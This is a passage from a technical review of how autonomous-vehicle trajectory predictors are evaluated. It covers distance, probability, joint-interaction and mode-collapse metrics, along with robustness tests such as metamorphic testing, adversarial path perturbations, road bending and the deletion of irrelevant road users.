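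0.05 × 1² + 0.95 × 0.80² = 0.658.

A forecast that rules out the turn therefore scores better than one that gives the true probabilities. The difference is small, but a safety test should favor the second forecast. This happens because the formula uses only the closest path's probability. The full Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all six probabilities, is lowest on average when the forecast gives the true probabilities.

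Waymo accounts for probability differently, using mean average precision (mAP), a score that Ettinger and colleagues borrowed from object detection. It sorts the predictions across the whole test set by confidence and treats each as a correct detection or a false alarm, using the miss limits above. At each confidence cut-off, precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of road users with a correct prediction. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each road user can supply only one correct detection, so extra paths with high confidence lower the score. In the experiment where minADE kept improving, mAP peaked at three predictions for the three- and five-second forecasts and at six for the eight-second one.

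Waymo then averages this score over eight types of movement, including U-turns and standing still, so that straight driving does not outweigh rarer types. Under the rules on Waymo's *motion prediction* page, a variant called Soft mAP determines the ranking, and miss rate is the secondary metric.

In the left turn, the confident "waits" paths would count as false alarms and the correct path would appear far down the list, so mAP would penalize the model in a way that minFDE does not. However, average precision depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that halved every confidence would keep its score, so mAP does not measure whether a confidence of 0.05 should have been 0.2.

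### Likelihood and calibration

Likelihood scores do depend on the size of the probabilities. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p(x | C), where p(x | C) is the probability density the predictor assigned to the future x that occurred, given the scene C. Lower is better. If the path probabilities stand in for the density, the left turn gives a score of −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a predictor that gave the turn a probability of 0.95. A predictor that gave it zero would have an infinite score. The average score is best when the predicted probabilities match the actual ones, so understating the probability of rare outcomes does not improve it.

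A weakness of likelihood is that it also depends on how tightly the predictor concentrates probability around each path. With a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.5 m, a position error of 2 m adds 8 to the negative log-likelihood, more than twice as much as giving the turn a probability of only 0.05. A low likelihood can therefore result from predicting the wrong manoeuvre or merely from too narrow a spread.

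A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, a tester sorts forecasts into bins by their stated probability, measures the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. The forecasts must come from many comparable junctions where drivers turn as often as they do in real traffic, so scenarios deliberately made more dangerous are unsuitable for this test. A well-calibrated predictor may still not be useful. If 5% of waiting cars turn, a predictor that gives every waiting car a 5% chance of turning is well calibrated, but it does not distinguish the drivers who are about to turn.

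### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually report one score for thousands of road users. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022), Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues proposed scoring predictors separately for each type of situation, as engineers already did when testing whole vehicles. To show why, they compared three models on Waymo's data. The first assumed constant velocity. The second, a neural network with memory called an LSTM, used only each road user's own past movements. The last, MotionCNN, had placed third in Waymo's competition. It used the map and the other traffic, and could predict six possible paths where the others predicted one.

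MotionCNN had the lowest error on the vehicles that Waymo selects for its competition. Its minFDE, averaged over all forecast times, was 3.86 m, compared with 5.68 m for the LSTM and 10.47 m for constant velocity. But the competition selects only about 7% of the trajectories in the dataset. On the rest, MotionCNN had the highest error at 2.30 m, compared with 1.83 m for constant velocity and 1.11 m for the LSTM. For vehicles that stood still throughout, MotionCNN's error was 1.86 m, while constant velocity had no error.

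The comparison is not entirely fair to MotionCNN, as Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, because its developers had trained it only on the selected trajectories, while the LSTM had learned from all of them. The result is little evidence of which design is better, but it shows that a good place in a competition is no evidence of how a model performs on traffic the competition leaves out.

Their category for vehicles that are stationary at first and then move off covers the left turn. Constant velocity had the lowest error there, at 2.85 m, slightly below the LSTM, while MotionCNN had an error of 3.11 m. Yet the constant-velocity model never predicts that a stationary car will start moving. It probably does well because many of these cars move off late and don't get far within eight seconds. Splitting the results by scenario does not reveal this failure if the score within each category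 is still an average distance.

Such cars make up about 18% of the dataset but only about 0.08% of the selected trajectories. The selected set also contained no pedestrians or cyclists who were initially stationary, but "stationary" meant moving at no more than 0.01 m/s, a speed that a person shifting their weight would exceed.

Averages also hide the worst errors. At 7.6 seconds, MotionCNN's mean final error for vehicles was 10.1 m, but its largest was 150 m, even counting only the best of its six predicted paths. The LSTM's largest was 120 m. Very large errors need checking before they are attributed to the predictor, because all three models had an error of at least 65 m after only 1.1 seconds, which looks more like a fault in the recorded track than a bad forecast.

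### What a single test run hides

Leaderboards normally report the result of one trained copy of a model on one fixed test set. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) built a framework for training and testing predictors under the same conditions. They used it to examine how much the result depends on the procedure, comparing four recent models, ADAPT, FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer.

The first tests varied the models' input. With 4.5 seconds of history, ADAPT had a minFDE of 1.45 m when it received a position every 0.25 seconds and 2.21 m when it received one every 0.1 seconds, the dataset's normal rate. Random variation in training may explain part of this gap, but the gap is about five times the difference that Bouzidi and colleagues found between the first and hundredth entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard. A longer history could also increase the error. At the 0.25-second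 rate, AutoBot's minADE was 1.48 m with 1.5 seconds of history and 2.32 m with 4.5 seconds.

Next they pooled Argoverse 2's training and test data, split them into nine equal parts, and trained each model nine times, holding out a different part for testing each time. On the official test set, FJMP had looked best at forecasting several road users together. Across the nine runs, its results varied so much that it could come out ahead of Wayformer or behind it. AutoBot's results also varied widely, while Wayformer's stayed close together. The models' random starting values changed along with the data, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. Either way, a narrow lead on a leaderboard may disappear when the models are retrained.

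In a third experiment, Schumann and colleagues took four predictors trained on Argoverse 2, which was recorded in American cities, and tested them on rounD, which was recorded at German roundabouts. Wayformer missed in 62% of cases, compared with 26% for a copy trained on rounD. Brief further training on rounD lowered the miss rate of the version trained on Argoverse 2 to 19%. Without that extra training, ADAPT had the lowest average error of the four, although Wayformer had the lowest among models trained on rounD.

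The roundabout data also made it possible to test how well the models predict whether a driver about to enter will go in front of the car already on the roundabout or let it pass. Distance errors do not measure this. Among the models trained on rounD, FJMP had the worst distance scores but was best at predicting these decisions. Its minFDE was 5.78 m and its miss rate 65%, against 2.98 m and 26% for Wayformer, but its calibration error was 0.26, against Wayformer's 0.50. FJMP was also slightly better at separating the drivers who went from those who waited, although all four models did this well. The calibration figures call for some caution because several of the models' values lie almost exactly at 0.50, which may be partly due to how the framework turns predicted paths into probabilities.

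## Failure to foresee how an interaction is resolved

At the German roundabouts, FJMP predicted the cars' positions less accurately than Wayformer but was better at predicting which of two cars would go first. This can happen because an interaction often has only two or three outcomes that matter to the planner, such as which road user goes first or which gap in the traffic a driver takes. A predictor fails in this sense when it gets the outcome wrong or leaves out the one that occurs, even if its predicted positions are only slightly off.

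A forecast that favors the wrong outcome is a less serious failure than one that omits the actual outcome. In the left-turn example, the forecast was wrong about who would go first but included the turn, so a planner that keeps several plans could have prepared for it.

### Accurate forecasts that do not fit together

A predictor can be accurate for each road user separately and still miss how the interaction is resolved. Suppose that at the narrow gap, car A goes and car B waits, and that a car that goes ends up 20 m from where it would have waited. The predictor outputs two futures, "both go" and "both wait". If a tester scores the cars separately, A's closest path comes from the first future and B's from the second, so both errors are zero. Yet neither future matches what happened, since the first is a collision and the second a standstill. If the tester must choose one future for both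 cars, one car is always 20 m off, so the average error is 10 m.

According to *Driving is a Game*, the problem arises because separate forecasts in effect average over the other road users' possible actions. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that combining these forecasts can produce scenes with collisions. Deleting the colliding combinations only partly solves this. At the narrow gap, it removes "both go" but raises the probability of "both wait" from 0.25 to 0.33, although real drivers rarely both wait.

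### Waymo's joint scores

Waymo's interaction challenge scores the two road users together:

joint minADE = (1/M) · min over i of Σⱼ ADE(i, j)

joint minFDE = (1/M) · min over i of Σⱼ FDE(i, j)

Here M is the number of road users (two), i runs over the six joint forecasts, and ADE(i, j) is the average error for road user j in forecast i. The minimum is taken after summing over both road users, so a single forecast has to fit both.

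Waymo counts a joint miss when none of the six forecasts puts both road users within the rectangular limits described in the previous section. According to its challenge page, each rectangle follows the road user's true heading at the moment of scoring, not at the start of the forecast.

A forecast can be a joint hit and still get the order of the cars wrong. Suppose two cars start at 11 m/s or more, merge into a tight queue, and after eight seconds A is 5.5 m ahead of B, measured between their centres. A forecast that swaps their positions has the wrong car going first, but it is still a hit because each car is 5.5 m from its predicted position and the limit along the lane is 6 m. A forecast with the right order is a miss if one car gets 7 m further than predicted.

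The overlap rate checks whether a forecast is physically possible, using only the joint forecast with the highest confidence. An overlap occurs if, at any time step, either road user collides with the other or with any object that was visible when the forecast began. At the narrow gap, this check would catch "both go" but would miss "both wait", as well as "B goes, A waits" when A in fact went.

For mAP, a joint forecast is correct only if both road users are within the limits. Waymo's page gives an example with four forecasts for one pair, ranked by confidence, of which only the second is correct. Recall reaches 100% at the second forecast, where precision is 50%, so the average precision is 0.5. It would have been 1 if the correct forecast had come first. Waymo groups pairs by the movement of whichever road user is listed first, a choice it describes as arbitrary, so a left turn across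 an oncoming car could count as a left turn or as straight driving.

Ordinary mAP counts a second correct forecast for the same pair as a false positive, but Soft mAP does not count it at all. Six nearly identical forecasts of A going first are therefore not penalized under Soft mAP if A does go first, even though they leave no forecast for the case where B goes first.

Waymo has no formal challenges in 2026, and these definitions have not changed. The interaction page still describes the 2025 version, which includes the 2024 metric updates. Waymo reports on its motion prediction page that in 2024 it improved how it sorts movements into types, with marginal effects on mAP.

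Benchmarks differ in which forecast they check for collisions. According to *ProgD* (2025), a predictor for several road users, Argoverse 2's joint benchmark checks the forecast with the smallest joint final error, which a tester can identify only once the road users' actual paths are known. Waymo's overlap rate counts a collision in the predictor's most confident forecast, but Argoverse 2's collision rate may not.

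Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, reproduce a snapshot of the 2025 interaction rankings, averaged over scoring times and types of road user. Their own model, Parallel ModeSeq, had the best scores, with a joint final error of 1.69 m and a joint miss rate of 38%, compared with 5.03 m and 78% for Waymo's simple baseline. Even the best entry therefore had no forecast that fitted both road users in more than a third of cases. A related model that forecasts road users separately missed in about 12% of cases in Waymo's other motion challenge, but the test scenes differ, so the joint requirement explains only part of the gap.

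In these rankings, a smaller distance error did not always come with a lower miss rate or a higher mAP. An entry called qcnet R braids had a smaller final error than one called IMPACT (2.09 m against 2.27 m), but it missed more often (48% of cases against 43%) and had a lower mAP (0.15 against 0.27).

### Mode collapse

Six predicted futures are of little use if they all have the same outcome. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is one kind of outcome, such as "A goes first". One cause is that training commonly corrects only the closest path, so nothing makes the other five cover different manoeuvres. Zhou and colleagues write that this often produces near-duplicate paths with confidences that are hard to tell apart.

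One proposed remedy is to generate the futures in sequence, so that each takes account of the earlier ones. Training then corrects the earliest future that fits the recording and pushes the later ones towards other outcomes. In a test on single road users, this training rule lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6% but raised the final error from 1.15 m to 1.19 m. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a developer who optimises distance error alone may lose some coverage.

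Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, measure collapse directly for pairs of vehicles whose paths cross or merge. To label the outcome, they track the angle of a line from one car to the other as the cars cross a junction. The line rotates clockwise if one car passes first and anticlockwise if the other does. Adding up the changes in its angle gives one of two labels for a predicted pair of paths, even if the predicted positions are inaccurate.

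Hugenholtz and colleagues next determine which outcomes are still possible. They keep both cars on their recorded paths and simulate two futures at each time step. In one, A accelerates and B brakes, and in the other they do the reverse. An outcome is feasible if its simulation contains no collision. The outcome is settled once only one of the two is feasible.

Before that point, a forecast is correct if its most probable joint future has the outcome that occurred, and covered if at least one of its joint futures does. It is collapsed if a feasible outcome appears in none of them, whether or not that outcome occurred. The collapse rate is the share of time steps at which the forecast is collapsed.

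Drivers' intentions are easier to predict one second before the outcome is settled than six seconds before, and errors made then matter more. Hugenholtz and colleagues therefore score each pair over at most the last six seconds in which both outcomes are feasible. They also record how long before the end of that period the forecast became and stayed correct.

In one scene from nuScenes, the learned predictor AgentFormer made 11 forecasts, half a second apart, before the outcome was settled. Its most probable future had the right outcome in nine of them. The last wrong forecast came 1.5 seconds before the end, so the time to a correct forecast was 1.5 seconds. The true outcome was covered in every forecast. But in the nine correct forecasts, all five of the model's joint futures had the same outcome while the other was still feasible, so the collapse rate was 82%. In the two wrong forecasts,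 the joint futures included both outcomes.

nuScenes contained few suitable cases. Of 16,756 pairs of vehicles that appear together, 351 met the criteria, which included reaching the shared part of the road within six seconds of each other. Only 41 of these were in the validation data used for testing, and only six had a full six seconds of recording before the outcome was settled.

| Model | Correct | Covered | Collapsed | Still wrong at the last open moment |
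|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 9.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 0% |

The first three columns show numbers of time steps, and the last shows the number of pairs. The oracle is an artificial comparison model that is given the paths the cars will take but not their speeds. It combines constant speed, braking and acceleration, discards the combinations that lead to collisions, and keeps the five fastest of the rest.

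The fourth model was the Categorical Traffic Transformer, which its developers designed to cover different interaction outcomes. Hugenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. The model's predicted futures were all identical, and where predictions were missing, the researchers assumed the car stood still. Its score of 49% correct on a three-second forecast is therefore not evidence about the design.

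The constant-velocity model was correct more often than AgentFormer, which suggests that the cars' current speeds and headings had already largely determined which would go first. The figures for the last moment amount to four pairs for AgentFormer and one for constant velocity, too few to rank the models. In two of AgentFormer's four pairs, none of its five predicted futures included the true outcome, so a planner would have had no warning of it.

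The ranking by joint distance error differed from the ranking by outcome score. AgentFormer had the lowest joint final error, at 6.48 m, compared with 8.41 m for the oracle, even though the oracle had covered every true outcome. The comparison is approximate because the distance errors were calculated over all scenes and the outcome scores over only the 41 pairs.

A collapse rate of 70% overstates the problem because it counts missing outcomes regardless of how likely they were. Hugenholtz and colleagues think that most of the omissions were harmless because the missing outcomes were unlikely. The rate also counts an outcome as included whether the forecast gives it a probability of 0.05 or 0.5, so the left-turn forecast would show no collapse. Some collapse is unavoidable in busy scenes. For example, three independent pairs have eight combinations of outcomes, which five joint futures cannot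 all include.

The method can also exclude dangerous cases, because its simulated cars accelerate and brake at no more than a comfortable 1.47 m/s². In the left-turn example, braking at that rate would delay the ego vehicle's arrival from 3 seconds to about 4. A car pulling away at the same rate covers at most 11.5 m in that time. If it needs 12 m to clear the ego vehicle's lane, the simulation ends in a collision and the turn counts as infeasible. A predictor's failure to include the turn would then not be counted as collapse, even though the car turned.

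### A yes-or-no question with unequal costs

*Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios* (Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov, 2022) reduces the forecast to whether the other driver will go in front of or behind the ego vehicle, which has the right of way. If the other driver enters the shared space at time t_A and the ego vehicle would enter it at t_C, the driver accepts the gap when t_A < t_C and otherwise rejects it.

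A forecast can help the planner only while the ego vehicle can still brake safely. If safe braking means braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle in the left-turn example needs 18 m to stop. It is 36 m away, so it can wait another 1.5 seconds for better evidence before braking. The benchmark tests predictors when the gap first opens, when the gap has a fixed length, and just before the last moment when the ego vehicle can still brake safely.

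Ordinary accuracy counts the two possible errors equally, although their consequences at the last useful moment are very different. If the model predicts that the driver will wait and the driver goes, the cars may collide. If it predicts that the driver will go and the driver waits, the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily.

Schumann and colleagues instead lower the probability threshold at which the ego vehicle would brake until no accepted gap in the test set falls below it. They then calculate the share of rejected gaps that fall below it. This share, the true negative rate under perfect recall, measures how much needless braking the model could prevent without missing any driver who accepts the gap.

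By this measure, a model that gives a probability of 0.05 to a turn that happens has not necessarily failed. Suppose three drivers turn, with predicted probabilities of turning of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05, and four wait, with 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30. The threshold has to fall to 0.05 to include the third turning driver. Two of the four waiting drivers are below it, so the score is 50%. If the model had given every waiting driver 0.05, the score would be zero, because none of them would have a lower probability than the third turning driver.

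A single unusual driver can therefore determine the whole score. The roundabout data contained only 33 accepted gaps at the last useful moment, so a random 20% test set would hold about seven. The motorway lane-change data contained none, so this part of the test could use only the roundabouts and a set of left turns from a driving simulator. The left turns had 369 accepted gaps.

Schumann and colleagues compared two predictors of full paths, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, with four models that give only the probability that a gap is accepted. To score both kinds on the same measures, the framework classifies predicted paths by whether they enter the shared space first. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) describes how the framework can also turn a probability into paths. It mixes paths from two predictors, one trained only on accepted gaps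 and the other only on rejected gaps, according to the probability.

Each model was tested on a random 20% of the cases and then on the 20% with the least intuitive behaviour, such as drivers who accepted a very small gap or rejected a very large one. In the unintuitive cases, where a good forecast would matter most, no model predicting at the last useful moment did substantially better than random guessing on both datasets.

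Elsewhere, logistic regression, a basic statistical method, was often the best of the four yes-or-no models. The yes-or-no models also beat the path predictors on lane changes, where the gaps were around ten seconds long, but the two did about equally well at the roundabouts and left turns. These results are weak evidence about current models because the datasets were small and the path predictors are now several years old. The newer predictors in *STEP* were quite good at separating drivers who went from those who waited at the same kind of roundabout, though that test did not single out the least intuitive drivers.

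### Emergency vehicles in SIREN-Bench

An emergency vehicle changes the usual right of way. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios with emergency vehicles by running two simulators together. SUMO simulates traffic across a road network and supplies the routes and lane changes. CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, turns these into steering, throttle and braking near the emergency vehicle. Every car follows rules, and its path depends on the traffic around it.

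In four of the benchmark's seven templates, the siren is off, and other drivers follow ordinary traffic rules while the emergency vehicle drives through a red light or stop sign. In the other three, the siren is on, and drivers either change lanes to clear the way or pull over and stop.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven learned predictors without retraining them. CSP, STDAN and BAT had been trained on motorway traffic, and EMP-M, EMP-D, DeMo and DeMo with RealMotion added had been trained on city driving from Argoverse 2. The table gives average displacement errors in metres over five seconds, with one predicted path per vehicle.

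| What the emergency vehicle does | Constant velocity | Intelligent Driver Model | Best learned model | Mean of the seven learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes between two queues | 1.63 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 3.21 |
| Drives along a lane that others clear | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.32 | 3.57 |
| Runs a red light, traffic in the same direction | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.26 | 3.57 |
| Runs a red light, crossing traffic | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 2.55 |
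| Runs a stop sign, traffic in the same direction | 1.95 | 2.68 | 2.13 | 3.34 |
| Runs a stop sign, crossing traffic | 2.86 | 3.29 | 2.50 | 4.82 |
| Turns right using the shoulder | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.94 |

No learned predictor had a lower mean error across the templates than constant velocity. The mean error was 1.44 m for constant velocity, 1.86 m for the Intelligent Driver Model, and 1.88 m for the best learned model, DeMo with RealMotion. BAT had the largest error, 7.08 m.

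This result depends on scoring a single path. The four models trained on city driving can each return six paths, and the closest had an average error of only 0.61 to 0.74 m. Some of their advantage over constant velocity here comes from having six attempts instead of one. Still, these models usually predicted a path close to what happened but did not rank it first.

The stop sign with crossing traffic was the hardest scenario for seven of the nine methods, and the learned models' mean error there was about two and a half times their mean error for shoulder use. The models trained on motorways raise the mean error in both scenarios. The four trained on city driving had mean errors of 3.20 m at the stop sign and 1.49 m for shoulder use.

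Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the interaction the emergency vehicle causes, but the evidence for this is thin. The constant-velocity model also did worst at that stop sign, where its error was more than three times as large as for shoulder use, so the movements there may have been less regular. The siren is off in this template, so the other cars do not make way as they do in the siren templates. The platform can replay the same traffic without an emergency, which would have been the natural comparison, but the benchmark does not include such runs.

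Each template has only one recorded episode, lasting 25 to 45 seconds, and all seven use the same map. The 7,062 scored forecasts overlap heavily because the researchers started a new one at every frame, and only 340 of them came from the hardest template. The learned models differed in both their training data and how much history they received. Because the other drivers yield by rule, an error may partly reflect a difference between the rule and human behaviour.

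Each published error is a distance for a single vehicle. These errors do not show whether a model correctly predicted which car would go first at the stop sign. The simulator logs every vehicle's path, so researchers could check this by applying the outcome labels of Hugenholtz and colleagues to the same episodes.

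## Failure as an unstable answer

Distance errors and outcome labels both depend on a reference future. A tester can check a predictor without one by giving it two versions of the same scene and comparing the forecasts. Suppose the left-turn example includes a car parked in a side street, where it affects neither driver. The predictor gives the turn a probability of 0.05 with the parked car in the scene and 0.40 without it. If the parked car does not affect the turn, at least one of these forecasts is wrong, whatever the oncoming car does next.

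*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) calls a predictor robust if its output stays consistent when its input changes slightly. Other changes should alter the forecast in a known way. If the tester rotates the whole scene by 90 degrees, the predicted paths should rotate with it, and if the tester bends the road, they should follow the bend.

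A stable answer can still be wrong. The constant-velocity model ignores parked cars, so removing one never changes its forecast. A predictor that gives the turn a probability of 0.05 with and without the parked car also passes the stability test, even if the true probability is 0.5.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They use it for programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as

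rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

Here x and y are two inputs to the program P. If the relation rᵢ holds between the inputs (for example, y is the mirror image of x), the relation rₒ must hold between the outputs. A pair that satisfies rᵢ and violates rₒ proves that P is faulty, but satisfying both does not prove that P is correct.

The test is valid only if the assumed relation between the original and transformed predictions is correct. Mirroring a scene is a reasonable test for people walking across a campus, but on a road it turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, and the new predictions of a model trained in American cities might reasonably not mirror the originals.

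Some predictors draw their paths at random, so two runs on an identical scene give different results, and an exact comparison would find a violation every time. To establish a normal range of variation, Spieker and colleagues ran YNet, a pedestrian predictor that draws 20 paths per run, eight times on each original scene from a set of drone recordings. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between each pair of runs. Next, they altered the scene, ran the model again and applied the same alteration to the original paths so that they could compare the two sets. They counted a distance significantly outside the normal range, at the 5% level, as a violation.

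Mirroring led to violations in 61% to 62% of comparisons for 4.8-second forecasts and 34% for 30-second forecasts. Slightly resizing the input image led to violations in 71% and 44%, respectively. YNet's paths can vary more in a long forecast, so a change of the same size is harder to tell from chance. The lower figures therefore do not show that YNet is more stable over 30 seconds. For the same reason, a very erratic predictor could pass the test, while one with almost no randomness could fail because its paths shifted by a few centimetres.

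Scoring only the closest of the 20 predicted paths hides much of the instability. Spieker and colleagues applied a similar test to mirrored short forecasts. About 27% counted as violations when the test used the average error of the closest path, compared with about 65% when it used the mean error of all 20.

### Small changes to a car's past path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a program to search for the small change to one car's observed past path that most increased the prediction error. The change could move the path by at most 1 m at any point and had to keep the car's speed and acceleration within the normal range for the dataset. They tested three models, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on 100 cases from each of three datasets.

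The average displacement error rose by 167% and the final error by 150%. In 62.2% of attempts, the forecast was off by an average of more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane. These are worst cases found by a search, so the 62.2% does not estimate how often ordinary disturbances cause such errors. The models also date from around 2020.

The scoring assumes that the car's future stays the same after its past has changed. *Stay on Track* (2023) questions this, because if a car swerves within its lane, it may be reasonable to predict that it will leave the lane. The 1 m limit makes this objection serious, because the lanes in these datasets are about 3.7 m wide and the cars about 1.7 m. A car in the middle of its lane therefore has about 1 m of space on each side. If it is moved the full metre, it touches the lane marking, and many drivers would then expect it to change lanes.

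This objection applies less to a test that limits the shift to 0.2 m, because so small a shift is hard to read as the start of a lane change. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, the average error still rose by 86%, compared with 239% at the 1 m limit, and 27% of forecasts were off by more than half a lane, compared with 54%. The result at 0.2 m is therefore better evidence of a fault in the models.

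Models that were accurate on normal paths were not always stable when those paths were altered. On NGSIM, a dataset of motorway traffic, Trajectron++ had a final error of 4.49 m before the alterations and 16.9 m after them, while FQA's error rose only from 9.45 m to 12.2 m. FQA was more stable partly because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, it relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so changing the rest of the path has little effect. Adding a map to Trajectron++ lowered its average error by 22% on normal paths and by 31% on altered ones.

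Training on randomly disturbed paths and smoothing the input reduced prediction error on altered paths by 26% but raised it on normal paths by 11%.

### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, left the shape of the car's past path alone and changed the road ahead of it. They took scenes from Argoverse and added a single bend, two bends in opposite directions, or a series of ripples, starting 5 m in front of the car. They also slowed the car down where necessary, so that it could take the sharpest bend without skidding:

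v_max = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road (they used 0.7), g is gravity and R is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 20 m, the limit is about 11.7 m/s.

A prediction failed if any point on it was off the road. This test needs no reference future, and it avoids the objection about swerving because nothing in the car's motion suggests that it will leave its lane. For each scene, the program tried many road shapes and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road.

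| Model | Off-road in original scenes | Off-road in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule that follows the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The rule's perfect score shows that a car could drive these roads. LaneGCN's 66% means that it failed on at least one altered version of about two-thirds of the scenes, which is different from failing on two-thirds of all bends. With the gentlest alterations, its failure rate was 8%.

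The result also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. When Bahari and colleagues counted predicted collisions with other road users as failures, the rate rose only from 0.55% to 1.68%.

They suspect that the models had learned to rely on past motion, because in most of the training data it reveals where the car is going. Further training on a mixture of original and altered scenes lowered LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to 46%. Its average and final errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m and 2.98 m, so the usual distance scores would have shown neither the weakness nor the improvement. *Stay on Track* reports a larger gain from describing positions relative to the lane instead of on a fixed grid, which cut off-road predictions by more than 90%.

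Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads like the ones they had generated, and found real places where LaneGCN failed. These examples show that such roads exist, but not how common the failures are.

### Removing road users who don't matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether forecasts depend on road users who do not influence the vehicle being predicted. Five people watched each 20-second clip from Waymo's validation data and marked every road user whose presence would affect how a human drove the ego vehicle. A road user counted as relevant if at least one labeller marked it. Even so, only 13% were relevant on average, and 24% of those were marked by just one labeller. The researchers then deleted the road users nobody had marked and had the models predict the ego vehicle's path.

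The average error hardly changed. For MultiPath++, minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But the error fell in 43% of scenes, so improvements cancelled out much of the harm. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction:

Abs(Δ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |minADE after deletion(i) − minADE before deletion(i)|

If the error rises from 0.5 m to 0.8 m in one scene and falls from 0.8 m to 0.5 m in another, the average error stays the same, but Abs(Δ), the average absolute change per scene, is 0.3 m. For MultiPath++, Abs(Δ) was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the six models tested, it ranged from 25% to 38% of the original error.

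The effect of deleting road users depended heavily on how many were deleted. Averaged over the models, Abs(Δ) was 0.131 m when the researchers deleted all the irrelevant road users and 0.145 m when they deleted all the relevant ones. It fell to 0.051 m when they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The models could therefore partly distinguish relevant road users from irrelevant ones. Much of the effect of deleting all the irrelevant ones may come from leaving the street unusually empty, since such scenes are probably rare in the training data.

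Roelofs and colleagues also compared the forecasts with each other, without using the recorded future. They drew both sets of six paths on a grid of 0.5 m squares and divided the number of squares that both sets covered by the number that either covered. A score of 1 means that the two sets cover the same squares. The score doesn't depend on speed or probability, so it would stay at 1 if only the probability of the left turn changed, from 0.05 to 0.40.

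Some of the changed forecasts were plainly wrong. In one scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the deletion. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may partly infer where the road is from the other road users, although the input includes a detailed map. More training data reduced Abs(Δ), which for one version of MultiPath++ fell from 37% of its original error with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it.

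### ControlledShifts and its BackgroundAgents test

In *ControlledShifts* (August 2026), Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues used the same labels in a new test. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenes, counted the irrelevant road users in each, and held out the 15% with the most. They trained the models on the remaining scenes, unaltered, and tested them on the held-out scenes with the irrelevant road users deleted. The table compares the results with those on ordinary validation scenes. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path.

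| Model | minFDE, ordinary scenes | minFDE, held-out scenes | Change | Collision rate, ordinary scenes | Collision rate, held-out scenes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 m | 12.76 m | +12% | 3.7% | 3.3% | −12% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | +27% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +12% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | +23% | 7.4% | 4.9% | −34% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | +21% | 6.7% | 4.2% | −37% |
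| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | +21% | 5.7% | 3.5% | −39% |

On average, minFDE worsened by 21% while the collision rate fell by 22%. The test changed two things at once, since the held-out scenes were the busiest in the dataset and most of their road users had been removed. Hagenus and colleagues treat testing on selected scenes and testing on altered scenes as separate methods. Combining them makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the scores, so these results don't show that the forecasts became less accurate but safer.

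The Naive model helps separate the causes of the larger distance errors. Its only input is the ego vehicle's past path, so deleting other road users cannot affect its forecasts. Its error still rose by 12%, so the held-out scenes were themselves harder to predict. The other four models' errors rose by 23% on average, and scene difficulty may explain about half of that increase. This estimate is rough, because a model that is already 11 m off may respond differently to harder scenes.

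In an earlier experiment, Roelofs and colleagues compared the same scenes before and after deletion, and their models' minFDE rose by between 0.5% and 8.5%. Deletion probably had a larger effect in the BackgroundAgents test, which had more road users to delete, but these figures also suggest that it explains only part of the 21%.

The collision rate may be lower in the held-out scenes because they contained less to hit. The number of relevant road users was similar in the ordinary and held-out scenes, but the ordinary scenes also contained parked cars and other irrelevant road users that a predicted path could run into. The Naive model's result can't separate this explanation from the choice of scenes, because both affect its collision rate. The fall in that rate amounts to only about 30 of some 6,750 test scenes, and the rise in AutoBot's to about 20, so either change could be due to chance.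 The falls for the other three models are too large to be explained by chance.

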